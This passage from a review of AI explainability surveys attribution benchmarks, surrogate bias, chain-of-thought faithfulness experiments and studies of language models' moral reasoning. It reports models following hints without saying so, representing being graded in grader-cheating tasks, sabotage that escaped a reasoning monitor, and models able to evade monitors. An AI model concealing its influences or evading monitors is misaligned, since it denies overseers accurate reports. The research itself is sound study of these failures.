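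Tables of facts about people are closer to most ethical decisions. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested three methods on 32 such datasets. Feature ablation, a close relative of occlusion, replaces one feature at a time with its average. These are the mean results for models with middling performance (F1 scores of 70 to 75), on cases that every model got right:

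| Measure | Better if | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | higher | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity | lower | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |

The first row shows how well the attributions match the change in output when the researchers alter each feature. This measure separates the methods clearly, and for cases that all the models got right, the methods ranked in the same order at every level of model performance. The second row also shows faithfulness, measured by removing features in order of importance, but the three methods differ little. The last row shows how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. LIME does well on this measure and badly on the first, so a stable explanation can be consistently wrong. Pereira and colleagues suspect that LIME's low faithfulness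 is due to its settings, in particular how near an altered case had to be to count.

Occlusion and ablation also do well elsewhere. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that occlusion usually scores highly on image benchmarks and integrated gradients does not, though many other rankings change with the model, the dataset or the order of deletion. This ranking probably has the broadest support. But occlusion and ablation score highly partly because they delete features and record the result, as most of the metrics do, which Pereira and colleagues acknowledge about their own figures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a similar problem with a metric that tests whether attributions add up to the change in output, since any method with the completeness property passes automatically.

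The benchmarks do support the advice drawn from the theorems to change a feature and rerun the model instead of relying on a more elaborate attribution.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) artificially strengthened or weakened 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with those SHAP's attributions implied. In the simpler of two set-ups, the attributions correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26), but their correlation with the direction of the effects was indistinguishable from zero (−0.05). Direction is the most important information for a patient who asks whether a longer wait would help or hurt.

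### Credit, bail and intensive care

The best-known retraining and scrambling experiments used photographs of birds, food and clothing. Tests on decisions about people have mostly compared explanations with each other or measured surrogate fidelity. Krishna and colleagues studied decisions about defendants and borrowers, and Shanklin and colleagues examined the notices in which US lenders must give people the principal reasons for refusing them. One bank has proposed choosing these reasons by their average Shapley contributions. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports some of the choices in this procedure, but that the mathematical properties of Shapley values cannot justify the rest.

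An explanation method can also work better for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested four methods that imitate an opaque model, some fitted around one case and others to the whole dataset. They used four sets of real records:

| Prediction | People | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | sex |
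| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | race |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | sex |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | race |

Surrogate fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the overall average. The intensive-care task is the closest of these to triage, but it involves predicting who will die, not deciding who gets a bed.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that a surrogate can misstate how unequally a model treats two groups, by the difference between its average errors on them. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 40% of women. A surrogate that wrongly refuses 10% of the men and wrongly approves 10% of the women will approve half of each group. It matches the network on 90% of people in both groups but doesn't show the network's 20-point gap. An auditor who checked only that the surrogate's fidelity was high and equal across groups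 would miss the gap, and would also need to check the direction of the errors. Such errors can happen by accident, but people can also deliberately design post hoc explanations to hide a model's use of a forbidden feature.

Balancing or reweighting the groups while fitting the surrogate reduced the fidelity differences in some settings but did not remove them. The problem extends beyond surrogates. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini and Erdogan, 2025) reports significant gender differences in the faithfulness of common attribution methods across three tasks and five language models. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated people using explanations to make decisions and found that larger fidelity gaps could make those decisions less accurate for one group than for another. A lender or hospital that reports only the average fidelity of its explanations could therefore overstate their quality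 for the people most likely to need them.

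## Experiments on the reasons language models state

LIME, SHAP and similar methods compute an explanation from outside the model, but a language model can also write its own. If someone asks whether patient A or patient B should get a kidney, the model might write several sentences about life-years and waiting time before it names A. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats this chain of thought as a different form of explanation from highlighted words and other free-text reasons.

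A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the question and on everything written so far. The sentences about waiting time are therefore part of the input to the choice, which makes a chain of thought different from the usual post hoc explanation. These sentences still do not make the model interpretable, because the choice also depends directly on the question, through billions of weights that nobody can follow, and the network need not use the sentences as a reader would.

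The text could therefore guide the model's choice, accompany a choice the model would have made anyway, or follow one it had already made. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed. It also cites Levy and colleagues' suggestion that a chain of thought is better understood as a place to store intermediate results than as a message to a reader. Researchers test these possibilities by changing something and observing the effect.

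### Adding a hint

The most common test gives the model an outside influence and checks whether its reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted one.
4. Count how often the reasoning in these cases mentions the hint.

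Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 and found that models followed hints that their reasoning never mentioned. Chen and colleagues applied it in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that, when a hint changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning more faithful, but that the improvement soon levelled off.

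Young's own study, from March 2026, covers many more models. It gave 498 questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, in 41,832 runs. Hints added as text changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to the model's size. It also depended on the kind of hint and on who was scoring:

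| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by a language-model judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose B in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden tag gives B as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found B | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

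The professor's row shows why these rates are hard to compare between studies. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge counted only reasoning that depended on the professor's opinion. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but treated the opinion as a reason only about half the time. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is nearly twice the one Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

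The differences between hints within the study are more informative. The models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure, the hint most like a doctor's stated preference for one patient. Young cites a related experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones across 445 logic puzzles. Whether a model acknowledges a hint may therefore depend partly on whether the hint seems worth objecting to.

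In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a hospital that passed on only the answer would usually leave out the only text that showed the hint's influence.

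### What the underreporting figures measure

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate from 9,154 trials on 11 models. Under an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Mehta concludes that about four in five influences go unreported.

This conclusion does not follow, because the figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect. In one trial, the question asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked a wrong answer as verified. The model gave the right answer without mentioning the tag, so its stated reasons may have been complete. The main experiment included 3,819 trials without an instruction to report hints, and in 382 of them (10%) the models followed a hint without mentioning it. About half of the 3,819 trials included a warning that someone was monitoring the reasoning, but the warning did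 not significantly change how often the models mentioned hints.

When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of their replies in the ordinary condition. Mehta takes this as evidence of deliberate omission. But the question was leading, and Mehta acknowledges that the models may have agreed simply because of its wording.

Telling a model to look for hints before answering raised the mention rate to 100% in the main experiment. However, Mehta also counted a reported hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that had none. The true rate of false reports may be lower, since the scoring program searched for words like "hint" and "notice", which would also match a statement that there were no hints. More seriously, in a separate comparison, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint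 from 29.5% to 53.2%. These changes are uncertain because the questions may have differed in difficulty between conditions, but they give little reason to rely on the instruction.

### Influences that arrive through documents

A hospital assistant built on a language model would probably pick up a doctor's preferences from emails or notes rather than from the question itself. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested preference cues in different places and forms, using 5,100 samples and 15 models with public weights. Each cue revealed a preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, or a utilitarian or deontological one. It appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched, and was either summarized plainly or left in raw form, such as an email chain.

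They used a stricter standard than a mere mention, and asked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Their main measure is

silent following = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision).

Silent following is the share of all answers that follow a cue without the reasoning stating the decision to do so. If half the answers follow a cue and the reasoning states that decision in 60% of those, silent following is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. In all 15 models, it was higher for cues in fetched material than for cues in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The reasoning also stated the decision less often with raw material than with a summary, even when both were equally clear to the models.

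Some of these cases could be coincidences, because an answer that takes a side may match the preferred side by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. The absolute rates may still be too high, but coincidence would not easily explain a gap in the same direction in every model.

They also asked another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect the tailored answers. Its score was how often it rated a tailored answer above an untailored one, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could read the reasoning, at most 0.02 higher than when it could not, so most of what it could detect was already visible in the question, the documents and the answer. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in silent following between fetched material and user messages in seven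 of the 15 models, but in four of those seven this was largely because silent following became more common for user messages.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Hint tests look for a missing reason. Another group of tests checks whether the reasons on the page had any effect. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, sampled 100 chains of thought for each problem from a model with 175 billion weights, then interfered with them in four ways:

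- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether extra computing time alone helped.
- They had another model reword it, to see whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information.

Dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording hardly affected it. So the benefit of reasoning did not seem to come from extra time alone or from a code in the wording. The effects of cuts and mistakes varied greatly between tasks. In the table, a score near zero means that the answer was almost always the same as with the original reasoning:

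| Task | Effect of cuts | Effect of mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the science questions, the model would nearly always have given the same answer without its reasoning. On the logic exam, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a chain of thought can change a decision without making it better.

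Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 175 billion parameters relied on its written reasoning less than one with 13 billion on seven of eight tasks, and that models relied on it less for easier addition problems. A likely reason is that a more capable model can reach the answer without writing anything down. Later work is more consistent with this explanation than with a simple effect of size. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes a study in which reliance on the text depended on how much computation the problem needed and how developers had trained the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

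This is discouraging for explaining many ethical decisions. Applying the three-point kidney rule takes about as much computation as an easy sum, so a strong model could choose a patient without using any of the reasoning it wrote.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that these tests, like most tests of attributions, have no ground truth to check against. If a model reaches the same answer after researchers insert a mistake into its stated reasoning, it may not have used the reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake.

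### Changing a factor the model cites

If a model's stated reason for choosing A is A's longer wait, a researcher can shorten the wait and ask again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) cites a study by Pawar and colleagues that uses this test. A researcher can also do the reverse, adding words that flip the decision and checking whether the explanation reflects them.

The test can wrongly reject a true explanation when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a model would put A first either because A has waited longer or because A would gain more life-years. Shortening A's wait leaves A first, even though the wait was a real reason. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence against an explanation than it seems, unless the researcher also changes the other factors.

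### Whether leaving out the hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network, so an explanation's failure to mention the hint does not prove that the stated reasons played no part.

They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where the hint test classed at least 80% of cases as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same cases. Replacing the entire reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. Another test altered a model's weights to make it unlearn a single reasoning step. In one model, at least half of the cases that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the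 answer when it was unlearned.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(with hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning),

where the old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. Suppose the probability starts at 10%. It rises to 30% if the researcher adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning, and to 35% if the researcher leaves out the hint but supplies the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 20 points and the indirect effect 25.

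For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on every set of questions. Some of the hint's influence therefore passed through the written reasoning, which was not merely a rationalisation of a decision already made. A tag that gave away the answer affected the models' answers mostly directly, while black squares placed beside the suggested answers affected them mostly through the reasoning.

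Zaman and Srivastava also make a weaker argument. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For one model, this chance rose to about 90% with 16 samples, which they take as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. But the chance would rise with k in any case. If each sample independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. They reply that the chance stayed almost flat for two other kinds of hint, which shows that hints differ but not that the missing mentions were mere omissions. The chance across 16 samples also overstates how often a patient, who gets only one explanation, would see the hint mentioned.

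The language model used to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the hint performed poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on cases where no words from the hint appeared in the reasoning, and their findings held.

Zaman and Srivastava have shown that reasoning can influence an answer without mentioning the hint. Such reasoning can still mislead the reader. An assistant might see a surgeon's note favouring A, then write three sentences that stress life-years and play down B's children, and these sentences might tip the choice. The text would pass the causal test, but B would learn nothing from it about the surgeon's note. This resembles the case of the racist judge who cites lack of remorse, except that here the stated reason does affect the decision. A developer who wants to know whether the text affects the answer can use Zaman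 and Srivastava's tests. The hint test is more relevant to someone contesting the decision, who needs to know what the text left out.

### Comparing the text with the network's activations

Zaman and Srivastava examined activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, using the logit lens. This technique converts intermediate activations into words by applying the model's final step early. In reasoning that never mentioned the professor, they found places where words such as "Stanford" and "professor" were among the five most strongly represented. These places tended to be near the word "answer", after transitions such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. Traces of the hint were therefore present in the network while it wrote reasoning that omitted the hint, but this does not prove that the network used them. The researchers also knew which words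 to look for, which an auditor checking for an unknown influence would not.

Anthropic has used interpretability tools on its own models in a similar way. Digital Applied (2026), a technology agency, summarizes the results from the company's June 2026 system card. In coding tasks with a high risk of the model cheating the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed signs that the model was representing that it was being graded. The model almost never mentioned this in its written reasoning. The effect was mainly on presentation, such as added caveats, and not on the code. The rate fell to about 3% in real use. In a test of sabotage on realistic software tasks, also described in the summary, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught every attempt, but it missed 9.2% when an added instruction stopped the model from narrating its plans.

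OpenAI measures a slightly different property called monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) found "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra models could evade its monitors, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which the models were instructed to do so. It has found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the older finding that models depend on their written reasoning mainly when a problem is hard.

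### True reasons that do not help

In Arunkumar's November 2026 study, exact rules made the decisions and language models only explained them, so the reasons for each decision were known. The seven rule systems covered three US benefit programmes and four sets of computer permissions. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals.

In one case, a family applies for public housing. Its assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. The explanation from the model Gemma-4-12B, that the assets exceed the limit, is true and cites the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

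An explanation gives recourse if some change to the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, would reverse the decision. To do this, it must cite at least one changeable fact from every sufficient reason. The family has two sufficient reasons with no fact in common, so an explanation that cites only one of them gives no recourse. Similarly, removing one of two bad actions in the robot planner left the plan forbidden. In six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of refusals with several reasons had no single true reason that gave recourse. The exception was a permissions system whose reasons all involved the person's role, so changing the role removed all of them.

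When a refusal had several reasons, the models' success varied widely:

| Models | Explanations that gave recourse |
|---|---|
| 8 to 21 billion weights | 23–70% |
| 27 to 32 billion weights | 44–97% |
| Leading commercial models | 92–99% |

The leading models' average fell to 84% with four or more reasons. Checking whether an explanation cited a true reason predicted whether it gave recourse no better than guessing. Language-model judges made the same mistake when Arunkumar asked them whether the reasons were correct, and rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, could almost always tell good explanations from bad ones.

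Asking the models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised success rates by 14 to 61 percentage points among the 14 models with the most room to improve. Asking what the person should change did not help. Giving three of the smaller models the full list of reasons, computed from the rules, worked best and brought their success rate to 95% on average. When Arunkumar withheld the rules from Gemma-4-31B, its success rate fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. An agency that uses a language model to describe decisions made by a system the model cannot inspect should expect success rates closer to the lower figures.

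Even these rates are generous, because an explanation counts as a success if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar also tested the changes that explanations proposed. When 13 models addressed the applicant directly, their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, although 37% to 95% of the explanations had counted as giving recourse.

The cases are artificial combinations of facts, so they do not show how often real applicants have several grounds for refusal. Another language model identified which facts each explanation cited, but it agreed with a human on 95% of a sample of 200. In the three benefit programmes, applicants could not reasonably change the result in between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons, for instance because one reason concerned citizenship. The most useful explanation in those cases would be that nothing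 the applicant can do will change the result, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models gave this explanation.

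## Language models' moral reasons compared with their choices

Arunkumar could check explanations against the exact rules behind each decision. No such rules exist when a language model chooses between two patients by itself, so researchers have mostly compared the model's stated reasons with its choice or with the reasons people give.

These comparisons can reveal different problems. Suppose a model recommends patient A for a kidney and writes that waiting time matters most.

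- **Inconsistency:** B has waited longer, so the stated reason favours B.
- **Disagreement with people:** most people think that dependents matter more than waiting time.
- **A false report of causes:** a surgeon's note led the model to choose A, and waiting time played no part.

A model can report its reasons truthfully even if it disagrees with everyone. If it chooses A but gives a reason that favours B, that is some evidence that its report is false or incomplete, since the reason cannot by itself explain the choice. A reason that fits the choice is only weak evidence that the report is true. Finding out what caused the choice still takes an experiment, such as the hint and truncation tests.

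### Moral reasons on a developmental scale

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided the development of moral reasoning into six stages. At stages 1 and 2, people want to avoid punishment or serve their own interests. At stages 3 and 4, they want to meet other people's expectations or uphold rules. At stages 5 and 6, they appeal to abstract principles, such as universal rights.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 language models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a doctor's choice about whether to tell a patient the truth. They prompted the models in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. A language-model judge then assigned a stage of moral development to each of more than 600 responses.

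| Stage | Models' responses | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86% of the responses were at the two highest stages, and neither the size of the model nor the wording of the request made much difference. The exact figures are a little doubtful, because the shares in the table imply an average stage of 5.12, which is lower than the average that Kasat and colleagues report for any of the six dilemmas (5.28 to 5.61). Both the implied and the reported averages are far above the human average of about 3.75.

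Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism". The stages are poor evidence for this. There is no obvious reason why a model that learned from adults' writing would pass through the stages of a child's development. An essay by a philosopher who meant every word would presumably also score 5 or 6. The scale classifies the kind of reason someone gives but does not measure whether that reason influenced the choice.

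The scoring is also circular, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. Developers train models to give the sort of answer that the top stages describe, and the models that judged the responses had similar training. Three judge models gave similar average scores, but no human checked the stages they assigned.

Kasat and colleagues also found that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, and they conclude that the models were not responding to the particular problem. That conclusion goes too far, because one answer might cite a patient's right to the truth and another the duty to save as many lives as possible, yet both could count as stage 5.

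The stage of each justification was fairly strongly associated with the action the model chose, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). However, some models gave stage 5 and 6 justifications for actions that seemed to belong at stages 3 and 4. This gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning.

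Kohlberg's theory assigns stages to reasons, not actions, so this result does not by itself show inconsistency. In one of the dilemmas, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. He could refuse because he fears prison or because he thinks a universal principle forbids theft, so a stage 6 justification for refusing may be consistent. For future work, Kasat and colleagues propose a better test, using dilemmas in which the answer that sounds most high-minded conflicts with the action that logically follows.

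### Switching between ethical theories

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked for changes within a single piece of reasoning. GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answered 1,200 short moral questions in four steps. They identified the issue, considered intentions and context, looked at the situation from several perspectives, and reached a judgment. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical theories, including Kantian duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The theory with the most points counts as dominant, and

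drift rate = number of changes in the dominant theory ÷ 3,

because four steps allow three changes. The average rate was between 55.4% and 57.7% for the three models. Only 16% to 18% of the answers kept the same dominant theory throughout.

Many of these changes may be slight, because the dominant theory got only 36 points on average. If duty gets 31 points and utilitarianism 29 in one step, and the scores are reversed in the next, that counts as a change. In one published example of a stable answer, duty and utilitarianism tie in three of the four steps, and breaking the ties the other way would have made the answer unstable.

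The human check on these points is also weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.859 between the annotators' points and the model's, where 1 means identical proportions. But if the model split a step's points 36, 25, 20, 12 and 7 among the five theories, an annotator who ignored the text and gave every theory 20 points would score about 0.89.

Switching theories could be a fault or simply a sign of considering several sides of a question. To find out, Huang and colleagues had six OpenAI models answer 100 questions under four conditions. The models either followed set steps or answered freely, and either chose their own theories or had to use one. The table shows how often their answers matched the labels in the original datasets:

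| | Free choice of theories | One theory only |
|---|---|---|
| Set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Restricting the models to one theory cut accuracy by 7.4 points when they followed set steps, but made almost no difference when they answered in free form. Huang and colleagues conclude that models judge best when they combine several theories in an organised way.

The experiment is good evidence against treating every switch between theories as an inconsistency. A person might also think first about a promise and then about who would get hurt. The experiment is weaker evidence that combining theories helps, because a single well-chosen theory might have done as well as a free choice. The 53.4% is an average over all five theories, some of which may suit a question badly. One of them derives morality from bargains between self-interested people, and no model in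 the main study kept to it through all four steps unprompted.

Huang and colleagues also tried to persuade the models to change 40 of their answers, using three kinds of persuasion on each. The models changed or modified their judgment in 88.3% of attempts when the original reasoning had switched theories, and in 68.3% when it had not. Citing a consensus of ethicists from famous universities worked in 97.5% of attempts. The models' original reasons evidently did little to keep them from changing their judgments. The models were inconsistent over time, but this does not show that their original reasons were false when they gave them.

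### A score called "faithfulness"

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether each change of theory was logically justified and to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A justified change scores that confidence divided by 100, and an unjustified one scores 0. The "faithfulness" of an answer is the average score of its changes, or 1 if it has none.

The three models averaged between 0.185 and 0.191, and nearly all of this comes from the automatic scores. For GPT-5, the 17.8% of answers without a change contribute 0.178 to an average of 0.188. The other 82.2% contribute the remaining 0.010, so they averaged only about 0.01. The judge seems to have rejected almost every change.

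Three human annotators, working from the same information, called the changes justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments. Huang and colleagues cite this to confirm that the changes were logical, but they also read the model judge's low scores as a sign that most changes lack explicit justification. These two readings seem incompatible. The judge may have been far too strict, or the annotators too generous, and until someone finds out which, the judge's score deserves little weight.

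Even a reliable version would not measure faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. The judge assesses whether one step follows sensibly from another, not whether either step affected the answer. A model could settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that moves smoothly from duty to consequences, while reasoning that jumps abruptly could accurately record how the model reached its decision.

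### The same verdict for different reasons

How much models agree with people depends on whether researchers compare verdicts or reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared both on 500 short cases. Three people and seven language models judged each case and, for three of the five types of case, chose their reasons from a fixed list.

The three leading models matched the human majority's verdict 88% to 89% of the time, but their reasons matched less well. When people and models could select several principles, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of principles both selected by the number at least one of them selected. For example, if one chose harm and honesty and the other chose harm and respect, the overlap would be 1/3. When people and models could select only one reason, the researchers measured the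 share of pairs that agreed.

| Reasons compared | People with people | Leading models with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The figures in the last column are low, but not compared with those in the first, because people often chose different principles from each other. A model that differs from one person may therefore be no further from that person than another person would be. The last column also includes four weaker models, so the leading ones may be closer to people than its figures indicate. The models' similarity to each other is more striking. Someone who consulted several models for a range of moral views would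 get a narrower range than from several people.

The most convincing evidence that the models and people disagree is that their reasons differ consistently in one direction. In one case, a driver refuses to pay a toll on the grounds that the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across the cases about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did.

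Differences like these affect what someone could contest. A person told that they broke a promise might reply that they never made one, but that reply would not answer a charge of disrespect. Machidon and colleagues caution, however, that the stated reasons are not evidence of what caused the verdicts. The same applies to the people's reasons. The study also had only five annotators, from a broadly similar Central European background.

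### Blame that does not affect the choice

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found a much larger disagreement over who should get a kidney. The two patients in their scenarios are alike except that patient A has no unhealthy habits, while patient B's drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to B's kidney failure. Hosseini and colleagues gave the scenarios to 12 models, testing some both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

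People and models agreed that someone like B is responsible for the habit, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But 67.6% of people would give the kidney to A, whereas the models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials. The models also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, with an average of 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

The models' answers are compatible, although the paper's title suggests a failure to act on a judgment. Someone can think that B is to blame for drinking and also that hospitals should not ration kidneys by blame. Hosseini and colleagues describe the models as internally consistent and note that there is no consensus in favour of allocating kidneys by behaviour. They warn that a doctor who sees that the model's answer matches their own view of B's responsibility may expect it to recommend A.

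Dickerson and colleagues found that language models rarely opted to flip a coin instead of choosing between kidney patients who differed in age, dependents and general health. Hosseini and colleagues think they got a different result because their own patients differed only in blame, which the models did not use as a reason to choose.

### Reasoning scored by experts' criteria

Comparing models with experts avoids treating the majority opinion of the public as the standard. *MoReBench* scores models' reasoning against criteria that philosophers wrote and weighted. Each dilemma has between 10 and 30 criteria, such as whether an answer identifies everyone affected, and an automated judge checks whether the model's answer meets each one. Strong models score roughly 60 to 75 out of 100, which some researchers take as a sign of weak moral reasoning.

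Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores are too pessimistic. A good answer to a dilemma does not have to mention everything relevant, so a model that omits a point may not have overlooked it. They therefore asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had. Lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the points in the philosophers' lists, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72.

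They also found that 44% of the criteria were too specific under the benchmark's own instructions, which require each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include. They used GPT-5.4 to propose more general versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review them. The average score of 13 models on the public dilemmas then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a good reason not to treat a score of 70 as proof of incompetence, but it is weaker evidence of competence. More general criteria are easier to meet, and the models that rewrote them were among the 13 tested. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. In the list-writing task, a model with 8 billion parameters did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models may reason about ethics nearly as well as large ones, but it seems more likely that these tests mostly reward naming familiar considerations.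 Nobody has scored philosophers' own open-ended answers, so it is unclear how a human expert would score.

Zhu and Lazar accept that such criteria cannot show whether a recommendation is consistent with the considerations before it. A model could therefore score highly by listing every relevant point and then recommending something those points do not support. Zhu and Lazar also leave open whether models make their judgments for the right reasons. The benchmark, like Moor's test of moral competence, checks whether models can produce good moral reasons but not whether those reasons led to the decision.

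### Looking for what caused the choice

Huang and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict the mixture of ethical theories in a step from the network's activations at one layer. The best layer was the 63rd of 81 in Llama and the 17th of 81 in Qwen. At those layers, the probes had about a fifth less error than a baseline based only on which of the four steps was being predicted. The activations therefore contain some information about the theories in the text. But a network has to represent what it is writing in order to write it, so the probes cannot show that the theories influenced the verdict.

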